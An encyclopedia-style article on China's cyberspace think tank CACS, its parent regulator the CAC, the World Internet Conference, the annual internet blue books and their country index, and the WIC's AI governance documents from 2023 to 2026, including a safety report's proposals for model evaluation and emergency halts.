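# The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the World Internet Conference

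## The academy, its regulator and the conference

The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies (CACS, in Chinese 中国网络空间研究院) is the think tank of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and censor. It leads the writing of two annual surveys of the internet, the "blue books", and releases them at the Wuzhen Summit, the World Internet Conference (WIC)'s annual meeting, held since 2014 in a canal town in Zhejiang province. Since July 2022 the WIC has also been a standing organization with members and a secretariat, chaired by the director of the CAC. Because the CAC oversees both the academy and the conference, it takes some care to tell which of the three did what.

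### A think tank inside the regulator

The academy's English name varies. Its books appear under "Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies", and some translators write "China Cyberspace Research Institute". In the author's note to the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *China Internet Development Report 2019*, the academy describes itself as "directly affiliated to" the CAC and aims to become a leading research academy in China and the world. Its job, on that account, is to supply theory, research, "intelligence" and technology for the state's plans and policies on network security and "informatization", the Chinese policy term for spreading digital technology through government and the economy. ("Intelligence" most likely translates a Chinese word for expertise and has nothing to do with spying.)

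The US-China Business Council (2021), a trade association of American companies that do business in China, describes the academy in much the same way in an overview of the CAC's structure. It lists the academy among subordinate bodies with practical duties, such as a centre that examines the security of IT products and systems and another that handles logistics. It gives the academy's duties as research, strategic advice, technical support, "talent support" and the two blue books.

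Four research institutes did this work when the academy described itself in the author's note to its *World Internet Development Report 2017*. They covered online content, cybersecurity, informatization and international cyberspace governance. The governance institute had the most obvious connection to Wuzhen. The content institute had no real counterpart in a Western internet policy think tank, since "content construction" is official language for promoting online material the party approves of.

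Secondary accounts date the academy's founding to 2015. It existed by March 2016. The author's note to Shen Yi's *网络安全博弈与中美战略关系稳定* (2016), a paper on cybersecurity in US-China relations, lists Shen as an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai and a specially appointed research fellow of the academy. This is consistent with a 2015 founding but does not prove it. If the date is right, the academy cannot have helped to organize the first Wuzhen Summit in 2014, and it became involved only after its parent had designed the conference.

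It is less clear who heads the academy now. When the academy released the 2026 blue books on 4 November, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, *《中国互联网发展报告2026》和《世界互联网发展报告2026》蓝皮书发布* (2026), carried a statement from an unnamed "responsible official" of the academy. Xinhua had taken the text from the CAC's WeChat account.

### One regulator with two names

The CAC began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office. According to *Cyberspace Administration of China*, a profile by the Chinese media publication Lingua Sinica, the CAC's powers now cover censorship, data security and the regulation of online content. It is also the executive arm of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Chinese Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs.

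The same institution is both the CAC, a state agency that issues regulations and meets foreign ministers and officials, and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is part of the party apparatus. Zhuang Rongwen directs it under both names. The party journal *Qiushi* published his article on the regulator's programme, *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (Zhuang, 2026), and introduced him as deputy head of the party's Central Propaganda Department, director of the party office, and director of the state agency.

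The essay is a good guide to how the CAC's leadership sees its work. Zhuang calls the party's overall leadership of internet affairs the essential feature of China's approach to internet governance. He repeats Xi's warning that a party that fails the test of the internet will also fail the test of staying in power. He adds that the things to be governed have expanded from information to include data, algorithms, large AI models and AI agents. The academy provides "strategic support" to an institution with these aims, so calling it a "think tank" should not suggest that it is independent of them.

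### Wuzhen from 2014 to 2021

The CAC and the Zhejiang provincial government hosted the summit jointly for its first eight years. Senior officials took part in the second summit. Lu Wei, then the head of the regulator, and Xia Baolong, the party secretary of Zhejiang, unveiled a digital museum at the opening of its trade fair on 15 December 2015, according to *China Internet Museum Debuts at World Internet Conference* (2016), a notice from CNNIC, the state body that runs China's .cn domain. Zhuang Rongwen attended as Lu's deputy and Li Qiang as governor of the province. Zhuang now chairs the WIC, and Li, now China's premier, gave the keynote at the 2026 opening ceremony, which China Daily's *WIC Wuzhen Summit* (2026) covered.

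The day after the museum opened, Xi Jinping called on the world to build a "community with a shared future in cyberspace". China's 2017 strategy for international cooperation in cyberspace, which China Daily (2017) published in two languages, opens with a version of this call. In it, Xi argues that because cyberspace is a common space for human activity, its future "should be in the hands of all countries", and that countries should therefore communicate more, widen their consensus and deepen their cooperation. The summit's organizers have treated the phrase as their permanent theme since Xi's call, as they wrote in a concept paper, the World Internet Conference organizing committee's *携手构建网络空间命运共同体* (2019). The paper divides the community into four communities of development, security, responsibility and interests.

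The formula alone commits nobody to much, but Xi gave it more content in the same speech by attaching four principles and five proposals. The first principle was respect for cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that each state has the right to govern the internet within its borders without interference from other states. Under this doctrine, a state can decide what its residents may publish and read, where companies must keep data, and which foreign services may operate. The organizers had already tried to win support for it at the first summit in 2014. Shortly before midnight, someone slipped a draft declaration that included "respect for the cyber sovereignty of all nations" under the doors of participants' hotel rooms. David Bandurski recalls the episode in *Taking China's Global Cyber Body to Task* (2022), a commentary from the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media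 and party language.

The rival idea is multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society run the internet together and states do not have the final say. An early model was the United Nations' Working Group on Internet Governance (2005), which the secretary-general appointed after a world summit in Geneva. Its 40 members came from government, business and civil society, and took part as individuals on an equal footing.

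Much of the disagreement is about the words "all countries" in Xi's sentence. Chinese officials present sovereignty as fairness between states. At the 2026 summit, Li Qiang asked for a more equitable order and a better *multilateral* system of cyberspace governance, meaning one that governments negotiate among themselves. A government that had little part in building the internet's present institutions may find that attractive. Bandurski objects that the doctrine moves rights from people to states. If each state judges its own internet, censorship and surveillance become domestic affairs, and outsiders lose the standing to criticize them on human rights grounds. The two positions partly address different problems, since equality among governments does not help a user whose own government blocks a website. A poor country's government, meanwhile, does not automatically gain influence when stakeholders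 are treated as equals.

The summit has always been partly a political meeting and partly a trade show. The World Internet Conference (2022) called the format "1+4", meaning the forums plus four other events: a ceremony for leading scientific and technological achievements, a trade fair (the Light of Internet Expo), a competition called "Straight to Wuzhen", and a presentation of model projects that carried the shared-future slogan. For the 2022 ceremony, the organizers collected 257 technology projects, of which a review committee chose 57 for a published collection and 15 were presented on stage. Of that year's 213 model projects, 60 went into a collection and 12 were presented on stage. The organizers later turned the technology ceremony into a prize, and a committee of 40 experts now chooses around 15 to 20 winners a year (World Internet Conference, 2024).

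### From event to organization

At a ceremony in Beijing on 12 July 2022, the WIC's founders launched it as what they call an international organization. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Inaugural Ceremony Held in Beijing* (2022) records a speech by Huang Kunming, then a Politburo member and the party's propaganda chief. Xi sent a letter of congratulation.

By the WIC's own account, the initiative came from outside government. "Multiple stakeholders" proposed a membership system modelled on common international practice, and six initiators "and other members" then registered the organization. Two of the six, Alibaba and Tencent, are companies. The GSMA, the worldwide association of mobile network operators, is the only one based outside China. Zhijiang Lab is a research laboratory in Zhejiang. The other two are state technical bodies, the domain registry CNNIC and CNCERT, the national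 centre that responds to network attacks. Both belong to the CAC, as does the academy, which is not among the six.

The new organization's three main organs are a General Assembly of members, a Council and a Secretariat. The General Assembly has supreme authority but meets only once every five years, so most of the practical power must lie with the Council, which runs the WIC between assemblies, and the Secretariat, which does the daily work. The WIC also invites well-known internet figures to join a High-level Advisory Committee, which gives advice but makes no decisions.

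Although the WIC is described as an "international organization", it has no founding treaty, and none of its six classes of member is for states. The phrase usually suggests a body like the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, which states created by treaty and vote in through their governments. The WIC admits institutions, companies and individuals. It exists legally through registration under Chinese law and has its headquarters in Beijing. It is a voluntary association whose decisions cannot bind any government, so its legal form is closer to that of the GSMA, one of its initiators, than to that of a UN agency. Its 2022 introduction names neither the authority that registered it nor a supervising body, so it is unclear how much legal control the CAC has over the WIC, as distinct from the influence it has through people.

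Applicants for membership fill in an online form. The World Internet Conference (2024) offers those who join the chance to host activities jointly with it, places in its special committees and working groups, research reports, publicity, and the right to call themselves members. Chinese state media counted more than 100 members from nearly 20 countries at the launch. By May 2024 the World Internet Conference (2024) reported 140 from around 30 countries. The total passed 170 by the end of that year, and the updated introduction, which postdates the 2024 summit, gives a figure of 190 from around 40 countries.

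The Wuzhen summit draws guests from many countries that have no members in the organization. *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕* (Liu, Wu and Xu, 2026) reports that about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions attended the 2026 summit. The WIC also keeps a list of partners, which includes Nokia, SAP and the Russian security company Kaspersky alongside Chinese firms and universities (World Internet Conference, *Collaborative Partners*, 2024).

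### The regulator's continuing role

The 2022 change did alter who is listed at the top of the programme. *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会将聚焦开源开放与共建共享* (Wang, 2026), a report from the press conference in Beijing, lists the WIC as host of the 2026 summit and the Zhejiang government as its organizer. The CAC was a joint host until 2021 but no longer has that title.

The CAC's director kept the top post, though. At the launch, Jiaxing Li reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *China's World Internet Conference goes 'international'* that Zhuang Rongwen would be the new body's "director-general". The Chinese title is 理事长, which means chair of the council, and Zhuang still holds it. Lu Le (2026), in *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会主论坛举行 庄荣文作主题发言 刘捷发言*, introduced him at the main forum on 3 November 2026 as both director of the CAC and chair of the WIC. In his speech, Zhuang asked for full respect for each country's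 cyber sovereignty. The secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, is a former deputy director of the CAC.

In the week of the launch in 2022, Bandurski predicted that the CAC would "in all likelihood" run the Secretariat from inside its own offices, with the WIC independent in name only. He inferred this from the party's usual practice. The appointments since then fit his prediction fairly well, since the regulator's present chief and one of its former deputies lead the organization. But they do not establish who employs the Secretariat's staff, who pays for it, or whether the Council ever overrules its chair.

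The CAC also still hosts sub-forums in its own name. The 2026 summit had 27 of these themed sessions, each with its own hosts and co-organizers. One, on 4 November, dealt with cyberspace cooperation under China's Global Governance Initiative. Li Zhuoning (2026), in *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会全球治理倡议网络空间合作论坛举行*, reported that its hosts were the CAC and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national science academy, which is separate from CACS. A CAC deputy director spoke alongside officials from Cape Verde and Tajikistan, and the forum ended with a chair's statement. On the same day, the CAC hosted a session on data governance with the World Data Organization and the state-owned National Data Group. Li Zhuoning (2026), in *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会数据治理论坛举行*, listed another unit of the regulator, its Data and Technology Support Centre, among the co-organizers.

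The academy did not host or co-organize these two sessions. It is also uncertain whether it has joined the WIC as an ordinary member or has a seat on the Council. Jiaxing Li noted at the launch that the WIC had not published a list of its founding members, and the organization's introductions name only the six initiators. The academy's firmest connection to the conference predates 2022. It belongs to the CAC and brings two books to Wuzhen every year.

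## The two annual blue books

The academy has released a *China Internet Development Report* and a *World Internet Development Report* at Wuzhen every year since 2017, so the 2026 pair was the tenth. In Chinese usage, a "blue book" is usually a survey by a research body, while governments publish white papers. The China report covers the year's internet developments in China in detail. The World report covers much the same fields for the rest of the world, and for several years it also ranked countries.

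### Who writes them, and who can read them

The academy writes the books with other institutions. China Daily reported that eight others worked on them in 2019. Some were universities, including Tsinghua, Peking and the Chinese-British Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University. Others were state technical bodies, such as CNCERT (one of the WIC's six initiators) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

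Foreign institutions reportedly contribute too. *China's Vibrant Internet Development Benefits World* (Zhong, 2023) describes the 2023 books as a joint effort with Chinese government departments and foreign think tanks. The WIC's list of its own achievements, which China Daily published in 2024, credits contributors "domestically and internationally" for the 2022 edition. Neither account names a foreign contributor, so it is hard to judge whether foreign institutions drafted chapters or only commented.

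The academy presents the books at a press conference during the summit. In 2019 its president, Yang Shuzhen, appeared there with a deputy head of the CAC's policy and regulations bureau. State media report the books' figures, often on the same day, and these reports probably reach far more people than the books do.

The English editions come out well after the Chinese ones. Springer and the Publishing House of Electronics Industry in Beijing released the e-book of the academy's 2017 World report in September 2018, nine months after the Chinese release. The academy's *China Internet Development Report 2018* came out in English in 2020. A different publisher, Sciendo, released the English edition of the 2023 World report in February 2025, fifteen months after the summit. By then the academy had released the next edition in Chinese.

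### Chapters and political guidance

The 2018 China report has eight chapters, on network infrastructure, information technology, the digital economy, government data, online content, cybersecurity, internet law and international governance. The World report follows almost the same order. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *World Internet Development Report 2023* (2025) adds a ninth chapter, on China's contributions to global internet development.

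In some years the overview at the front is the most interesting part. In the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *World Internet Development Report 2022*, the overview contains the country index and twelve country profiles, including those of the United States, China, Russia and South Africa. The 2026 World report has nine chapters and about 110,000 Chinese characters, according to Li Jiewei's (2026) *Zhejiang Daily* report from the launch, *蓝皮书里的人工智能时代新变局*.

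The academy is open about the books' political basis. The 2026 announcement, which the state-run news site China.com.cn took from the CAC's WeChat account, lists the China report's main features. The first is the use of Xi Jinping's thought on building China into a cyber power as a "scientific guide". The announcement also ties the report to the party's 20th congress, a speech Xi gave at a Politburo study session, and the new five-year plan. A year earlier, China Daily described both books as "fundamentally guided" by the same body of thought.

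As early as 2018, the academy set out three principles for the compilers in its foreword to that year's report. The first was Xi's thought, as the theoretical basis; the second was China's practice; and the third was "comprehensiveness, accuracy, and objectivity."

Chinese state institutes put such phrases in many documents, and declarations of loyalty do not make a table of broadband speeds wrong. They have more effect in the chapters on content, law and diplomacy, where some headings state the conclusion. The 2018 chapter on online content is titled "Cleaner Cyberspace", and a heading in the diplomacy chapter calls Xi's community with a shared future "An Irresistible Trend". Similarly, the announcement of the 2026 World report treats international cooperation on cyberspace in general as progress towards that community. On this reading, an agreement on cybercrime counts as support for Xi's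 formula even if its signatories have never endorsed the phrase.

### The country ranking

The most original part of the books is the Global Internet Development Index. When the academy introduced it in 2017, Yang Shuzhen said it turned Xi's thought on global internet governance into standards and an index, as quoted in Newsgd's *World internet report released, Guangdong tops nationwide*. Yang also said, in Pandaily's *Report on World Internet Development Names US, China and South Korea*, that international indexes concentrate on per-capita measures and so don't reflect the importance of totals, such as the number of internet users. The academy's index uses both per-capita measures and totals.

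The Global Internet Development Index scores countries on infrastructure, innovation capacity, industrial development, internet application, cybersecurity and internet governance. In 2020 these six dimensions split into 17 second-level and 33 third-level indicators, according to China Daily's *每日一词∣世界互联网发展指数 Global Internet Development Index* (2020). China ranked second to the United States that year. It was second again in Global Times' *China ranks 2nd in world internet development in 2022* (2022) and W.Media's *China Seizes Second Spot in Global Internet Development* (2023).

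| Edition | Countries | Leading countries, in order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38 | United States, China, South Korea, Japan, United Kingdom | Pandaily |
| 2019 | 48 | United States, China, South Korea, United Kingdom, France | China Daily |
| 2020 | 48 | United States, China, Germany, United Kingdom, Singapore | China Daily |
| 2022 | not reported | United States, China, Germany, Sweden, Netherlands | Global Times |
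| 2023 | 52 | United States, China (order of the others not reported) | W.Media |

Yang's point about totals is reasonable, because a country with a billion users has more influence on global markets and technical standards than a small country where everybody is online. But using totals also helps China a great deal.

Suppose an index had only two indicators, the number of users and the share of the population online, with 100 as the best possible result on each. In mid-2022 China had 1.051 billion users, more than any other country, and 74.4 percent of its people were online. It would score 100 and 74.4. A country of six million people with 99 percent of them online would score about 0.6 and 99. If *w* is the weight on the user total, the overall scores are:

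- China: 100*w* + 74.4(1 − *w*)
- The small country: 0.6*w* + 99(1 − *w*)

China wins as soon as *w* is above roughly 0.2. With no weight on totals, it loses by almost 25 points.

The real index has many more indicators, and the public summaries omit the weights and nearly all the scores. Pandaily reported a score of 57.66 for the United States in 2017, but nobody can reproduce it without the weights and the value of each indicator. Readers therefore cannot tell from the summaries whether China's second place reflects broad strength or mostly its size.

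The rankings below the top two change a lot between editions. South Korea was third in 2019, outside the top five in 2020 and sixth in 2022. France, fifth in 2019, and Japan, fourth in the first edition, had both left the top ten by 2022. National networks and industries do not usually change that fast, so the movement more likely reflects close scores or changes in method. The academy said in 2019 that it had revised its evaluation system, algorithm and data collection. The rankings are therefore an unreliable guide to change over time.

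The China report has had its own index of 31 provincial-level regions. In 2019 the index had three levels, with six, 17 and 50 indicators, and Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong led. The academy set the weights with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which experts compare indicators two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. If there were only two indicators, and the experts judged infrastructure to be twice as important as governance, the weights would be two thirds and one third. The arithmetic is standard, but the weights depend on which experts the academy asked. Unlike the country ranking, this index also has an administrative purpose. The academy published separate provincial rankings for each field in 2019, and China Daily described them as a way to guide and encourage internet development and governance across the country.

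The country ranking may no longer exist. The official announcements for 2025 and 2026 don't mention an index or a rank for China. The 2026 text instead describes surveys of Asia, the Americas, Europe, Africa and Oceania. The academy could still be printing a ranking in the overview, where it appeared in 2022. But state media put China's second place in a headline when they had a ranking to report, so their silence now suggests that the academy has dropped it or no longer wants to promote it.

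### AI in the 2025 and 2026 editions

AI had become a main theme by 2025. In that year's World report, the academy described better reasoning in large language models and named multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, as the leading edge of research. It also noted growing interest in "embodied" AI, which controls robots and other machines. According to China Daily (2025), the academy advised countries to cooperate on AI's risks on the basis of respect for sovereignty, extending the summit's older doctrine to AI.

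Most of the numbers that year were about capacity. China Daily reported that China held 60 percent of the world's AI patents and had 788 EFLOPS of computing power for AI by the end of June 2025. (One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second.)

The 2026 figures are more about use and markets. China Radio International summarized them in German, in *Blaubücher der Welt-Internet-Konferenz 2026 veröffentlicht* (2026):

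- China had 924 generative AI services by June 2026.
- Its models processed an average of 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, more than 1,000 times the level of two years before. (Tokens are the fragments of text or other data that a model reads and writes.)
- The Chinese market for companies' AI agents was worth 21.2 billion yuan in 2025, and the market for embodied AI about 915 billion.
- AI could bring the world economy $22.3 trillion by 2030, or 3.7 percent of global GDP.

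The figure of 915 billion yuan is translated correctly, although it is 43 times the market for agents. Li Jiewei gives the same amount in Chinese, 9150亿元, with growth of 20.4 percent over the year before. A market that large must be broadly defined, perhaps to include industrial robots or smart vehicles, but neither article gives a definition.

The German text describes the 924 services as launched. Judging by Li Jiewei's figures, the academy was more likely counting services that had completed filing with the authorities. By the end of August, 1,112 services had done so, and another 731 AI applications or functions had completed a simpler registration. A service can complete filing and still have few users, so the count is a better measure of regulatory filings than of the industry.

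The $22.3 trillion in the forecast for 2030 is presumably a cumulative total over several years, because it is too large to be 3.7 percent of one year's world GDP. World GDP is somewhere above $110 trillion a year, and 3.7 percent of that is about $4 trillion. A sum of $22.3 trillion is 3.7 percent of about $600 trillion, or roughly five years of world output.

The 2026 China report also covers AI safety, mainly through law and enforcement. A representative of the academy pointed to a new article on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law. Officials have run campaigns against companies that failed to file their services or label AI-generated content, and against "data poisoning" (corrupting the material that models learn from).

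### Where the figures come from

Much of the data in the blue books comes from other organizations. The 2022 China report's count of 1.051 billion Chinese internet users, or 74.4 percent of the population, matches the mid-2022 edition of the *Statistical Report on Internet Development in China*, which the domain registry CNNIC publishes twice a year. The 2023 figure of 1.079 billion also comes from CNNIC's survey. A newspaper that attributes these figures to a blue book is crediting the academy for the work of CNNIC, which is also part of the CAC.

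In a second case, the academy may have presented a four-year-old estimate as current. Headlines from the 2025 launch said China had 40.3 percent of 6G patent applications, the same share that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published in 2021 from a study of some 20,000 applications. The share could have stayed the same by chance, but that seems unlikely in such a young field.

The 2022 World report credits many of its figures to outside bodies, including the UN's trade and development agency, the market-research firm IDC and China's industry ministry. A reader with the book can check the figures against those sources. Compiling figures this way is fine, but press stories that drop the credits can mislead readers by making the blue book appear to be the source.

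### Their worth as research

The index and the provincial comparison are the academy's own work and the hardest parts to check from outside. Other indexes are documented more fully. The Network Readiness Index (2025), an international ranking of countries' use of digital technology, includes technical notes, definitions of its sources and a statistical audit by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Measuring digital development* (2026), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, is narrower. It combines indicators of access, adoption, affordability and infrastructure, and does not score how well a state governs the internet.

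In 2022, the academy's index again put China second in the world. That same year, Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights and civil liberties, found that users in China had the least internet freedom for the eighth year in a row. Both can be right about what they measure, since a country can have excellent networks and heavy censorship. But internet governance is one of the academy's six dimensions, and an institute that belongs to the censor is unlikely to take points off for censorship.

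The academy's reasoning can also be loose. In the 2023 World report, it looked at 21 developing countries and found that internet use in 15 of them, including Laos, Myanmar and Angola, had grown faster than the average for a group of developed countries. All were partners in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade. According to Zhong, the academy concluded that this "to some extent" shows the initiative's catalytic effect.

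The finding shows very little. Countries with few users tend to grow faster because they have more room to grow. A country that goes from 20 to 25 users per 100 people has grown by 25 percent, while one that starts at 95 can grow by about five percent at most. To find an effect of the initiative, the academy would have to compare partners with similar countries outside it, before and after the partners joined. W.Media reported the finding without the hedge, saying the initiative had a "notable positive influence".

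The chapter lists give some idea of what the books omit, though omissions are harder to show than bad inferences. The 2018 China report has sections on the growing influence of "positive publicity" and on the removal of illegal information. No heading in its table of contents mentions the blocking of foreign websites or the burden of content controls on users and companies. The tone was similar in 2026. In *这部蓝皮书，透视中国互联网发展历程*, an article for the state-run Guangming Online, Zhang Chenhao (2026) lists the consolidation of "mainstream" opinion online among the year's achievements. The launch coverage gives the number of AI services that completed filing but not the number that the authorities turned away.

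Independent reviews seem to be rare. Amit Rudra, who reviewed the 2017 World report for *Computing Reviews* in 2019, called it "a prodigious read", valued its comparisons between countries, and thought it useful for researchers of internet-related information technology. This praise comes from an extract that a bookseller uses to promote the book.

In the 2018 foreword, the academy hoped that the China report would be a "new window" through which the world could learn about the country's internet, and the report partly serves that purpose. It gives foreigners who don't read Chinese a collection of laws, plans and statistics that would otherwise take weeks to find, arranged by how important the regulator considers them. For individual statistics, CNNIC or the ministry that produced them is still a more reliable source. The books are better evidence of how the CAC wants others to see China's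 internet, a subject on which the academy is highly authoritative.

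## AI forums and documents, and who produces them

Since 2023 the WIC has issued its own texts on AI at Wuzhen, in addition to the blue books: an action plan, a "consensus" on generative AI, several research reports and, in November 2026, an initiative on open AI. None of them is binding. Where the WIC has named the writers, they come mainly from a Beijing institute for AI safety and from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which has also worked on the blue books. None of the named writers is from CACS.

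### The 2023 action plan and consensus

The earliest of these documents, the AI for Social Good Action Plan (2023–2025), had little to do with safety. Liang Hao, the WIC's executive deputy secretary-general, released it on 26 June 2023 in Qufu, Shandong province. According to a notice from the World Internet Conference (2023), it sets out four actions: a global coordination mechanism, joint projects, training, and publicity for charitable uses of AI. China Daily's *Conference launches plan to unlock AI's potential for social good* (2023) presents all four as tasks for the WIC, so AI developers have no duties under the plan.

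The WIC built the plan from 33 projects it received from companies such as Google, Intel, Starbucks and Alibaba, and from institutes including CAICT (World Internet Conference, 2023). The plan is closer to a catalogue of corporate good works than to a policy. It has six themes, including biodiversity, medical services and education, and covers the four actions in one page each at the end.

The WIC turned to generative AI in August 2023, when it convened a Working Group on AI in Beijing. According to the World Internet Conference's *WIC establishes working group to promote AI development* (2023), the group had nearly 40 members, who were already preparing a report for the November summit. The WIC issued a research report and a consensus at Wuzhen on 9 November. Global Times credited China in its headline, *China releases research paper on developing responsible generative AI* (2023).

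The World Internet Conference's *Consensus on Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has ten points. One is general, and three are about promoting the technology, including by open-sourcing models where this is safe. The other six are about governing it. The risks it lists are fairly ordinary and do not include weapons: attacks through prompts, inaccurate output, over-reliance by users, deliberate misuse, leaks of personal data, and bias. The Chinese text is more specific than the English about human control, asking that people be able to supervise a system and take it over in time (及时接管), where the English has only "supervised and controlled by humans in a timely manner".

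The group asks developers, among other things, to:

- make sure people know when they are dealing with generative AI;
- disclose what their systems can and cannot do, where it is safe to do so, and open channels for outside supervision;
- get consent before training on personal data;
- keep results traceable, so that somebody is liable if damage occurs;
- use red-team testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), watermarks and content filters to bring output closer to human values.

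These are sensible requests, but the group set no thresholds. A company that spent one afternoon on red-team testing could say it had complied. The text also has no signatories, no deadlines and no body to check compliance.

The "consensus" in the World Internet Conference's *Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence Research Report and Consensus* (2023) is that of a working group with listed participants from some 40 organizations. Most of these are Chinese companies and universities. The list also includes the Chinese branches of Intel, IBM and Cisco, and a few people from standards bodies such as the British Standards Institution and the ITU. All seven editors worked at CAICT, and three WIC staff members took part. CACS is not on the list.

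The research report wrongly lists OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, as having 1.1 billion parameters, when the real figure is about 117 million. The consensus had a little influence at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly multistakeholder meeting on internet policy. A 2024 workshop proposal there, *Developing tools for responsible application of gen AI*, took up its points on liability and traceability.

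### A standing committee

The WIC's Specialized Committee on AI first met in Wuzhen on 20 November 2024. The World Internet Conference (2024) described it as the organization's first permanent specialized branch and counted over 170 members. A year later, the World Internet Conference (2025) counted over 190. The committee has three programs, covering standards, AI safety and governance, and industry.

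The WIC calls the committee an international platform. The CAC, however, said in a statement that the committee would help promote China's own perspective on how to govern AI, according to *China creates AI advisory body, with Alibaba Cloud founder as chief expert* (Jiang and Cao, 2024).

Its leadership is mostly Chinese. The World Internet Conference (2025) lists five co-chairs, two of whom work in Europe: Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Schahram Dustdar of TU Wien. Most of the 27 vice-chairs come from Chinese companies, universities and state media, with a few from the Chinese operations of AMD, Cisco, Nokia and SAP. The chief chair is Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud and directs Zhejiang Lab. Alibaba and the lab, which appears as "Zhijiang Lab" in the WIC's founding papers, are two of the WIC's six initiators.

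The WIC also published a survey, the *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024), in the week of the committee's first meeting. The report covers the UN's resolutions on AI and its plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue. The committee's own reports came the next year.

### The 2025 reports on standards and safety

John Higgins, chairman of the International AI Governance Association, presented the *Global Artificial Intelligence Standards Development Report* at Wuzhen on 9 November 2025 (World Internet Conference, 2025). He leads the Standards Program with Wei Kai, head of CAICT's AI institute. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, attributes the report to Higgins's and Wei's organizations in *Global AI Standards Development Report Released in China in 2025*.

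In its summary, the World Internet Conference (2025) names four obstacles to common standards: the speed of the technology, the complexity of its supply chain, different philosophies of governance, and the absence of Global South countries. It recommends cooperation to address them. A technical standard is usually voluntary until a regulator or a customer requires it, and this report is even further from being binding because it advises others on how to write standards. The program was still at the discussion stage in May 2026, when Wei moderated a symposium in Beijing on standards for responsible AI, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

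The safety report is much more ambitious. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who lead the AI Safety and Governance Program, released it on 8 November 2025 (World Internet Conference (2025)). Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Ó hÉigeartaigh is a researcher at Cambridge and was the founding executive director of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The program had already produced a report on AI and sustainable development, which the WIC released in Hong Kong that April (*WIC releases report on AI governance* (2025)).

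*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, covers a much wider range of risks than the 2023 consensus. It begins with models that nobody can fully interpret or defend against attack, followed by fraud, deepfakes, discrimination and interference in elections. It ends with dangers to strategic security, critical infrastructure and "human survival", including the loss of human control over AI.

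Some of their numbers need careful reading. They report that AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, using the OECD's incident monitor. The monitor draws on news reports, so part of the increase comes from greater press coverage. Right after a figure on deepfakes, they also cite losses of $10.5 trillion a year from "related" cybercrime, but that number is a familiar industry projection for all cybercrime.

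The appendix proposes 25 mechanisms, each with a precedent from another field. Several would matter a great deal if states adopted them:

- Companies and research institutions would have to carry out standardized risk assessments and share the results.
- Evaluators would test high-risk frontier models for dangerous capabilities and potential misuse, and report across borders. The precedents are the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the duty to notify other states of a nuclear accident.
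- In an emergency, governments would act together to suspend experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows.
- States would coordinate the management of computing power, chips, data and algorithms.

Zeng and colleagues suggest running such a system through a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly and "necessary implementation and oversight authority". Members would take on binding obligations gradually, through international conventions. For now, the report is meant only as "a reference for all stakeholders". Its recommendations depend on the hardest part of the scheme, which is getting the governments that host the leading AI laboratories to agree to outside oversight.

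The report is also political. Zeng and colleagues criticize "some countries" for export controls and technological blockades, and their footnotes show they mean the United States. They present China's rules on labelling AI-generated content as an example of regulation. The last chapter combines the UN, multilateralism and sovereign equality with a "community with a shared future for humankind", the broader version of Xi's formula for cyberspace. Another chapter deals with companies, researchers and the public, so the plan is not purely state-centred, but states would hold final authority.

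The writing group had 14 members: five from Zeng's institutes, seven from the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two from the WIC. Dozens of others "provided contents or comments", among them Hall, the philosopher Vincent Müller, Anna Abramova of the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, and staff of Tencent and Alibaba Cloud. The list does not distinguish those who supplied text from those who only commented, so being listed is weak evidence that a foreign contributor endorses every proposal.

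In March 2026 the program's members met in Beijing to discuss the outline of a new report on the risks of frontier AI, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

### The open AI initiative of 2026

Open source was the theme of the 2026 summit, and the main AI document was the Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence. The WIC released it at the main forum, on 4 November according to Cailian Press' *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议 推动算力数据共建共享* (2026). The fullest account is by Xu Yiping of The Paper, a Shanghai news site, in *从两个视角，盘点2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会* (2026). The initiative has 18 proposals under four heads:

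- openness and development;
- security and trustworthiness;
- dialogue and governance;
- mutual benefit and inclusiveness.

The WIC calls on governments, international organizations, technology companies, technical communities and the public to give development and security equal weight. It also asks them to treat openness as public infrastructure for AI and as the starting point for governing it.

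Neither Xu nor Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) lists the 18 proposals or names a drafter. It is therefore unclear which risks come under "security and trustworthiness", or what a company that publishes its models would have to do about them. Legally, the initiative is an appeal, and neither account mentions signatories or monitoring.

It is also hard to reconcile with the previous year's safety report. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers a computer needs to run it), the government cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. The emergency halt that Zeng and colleagues proposed would therefore be far less effective if open models were widespread.

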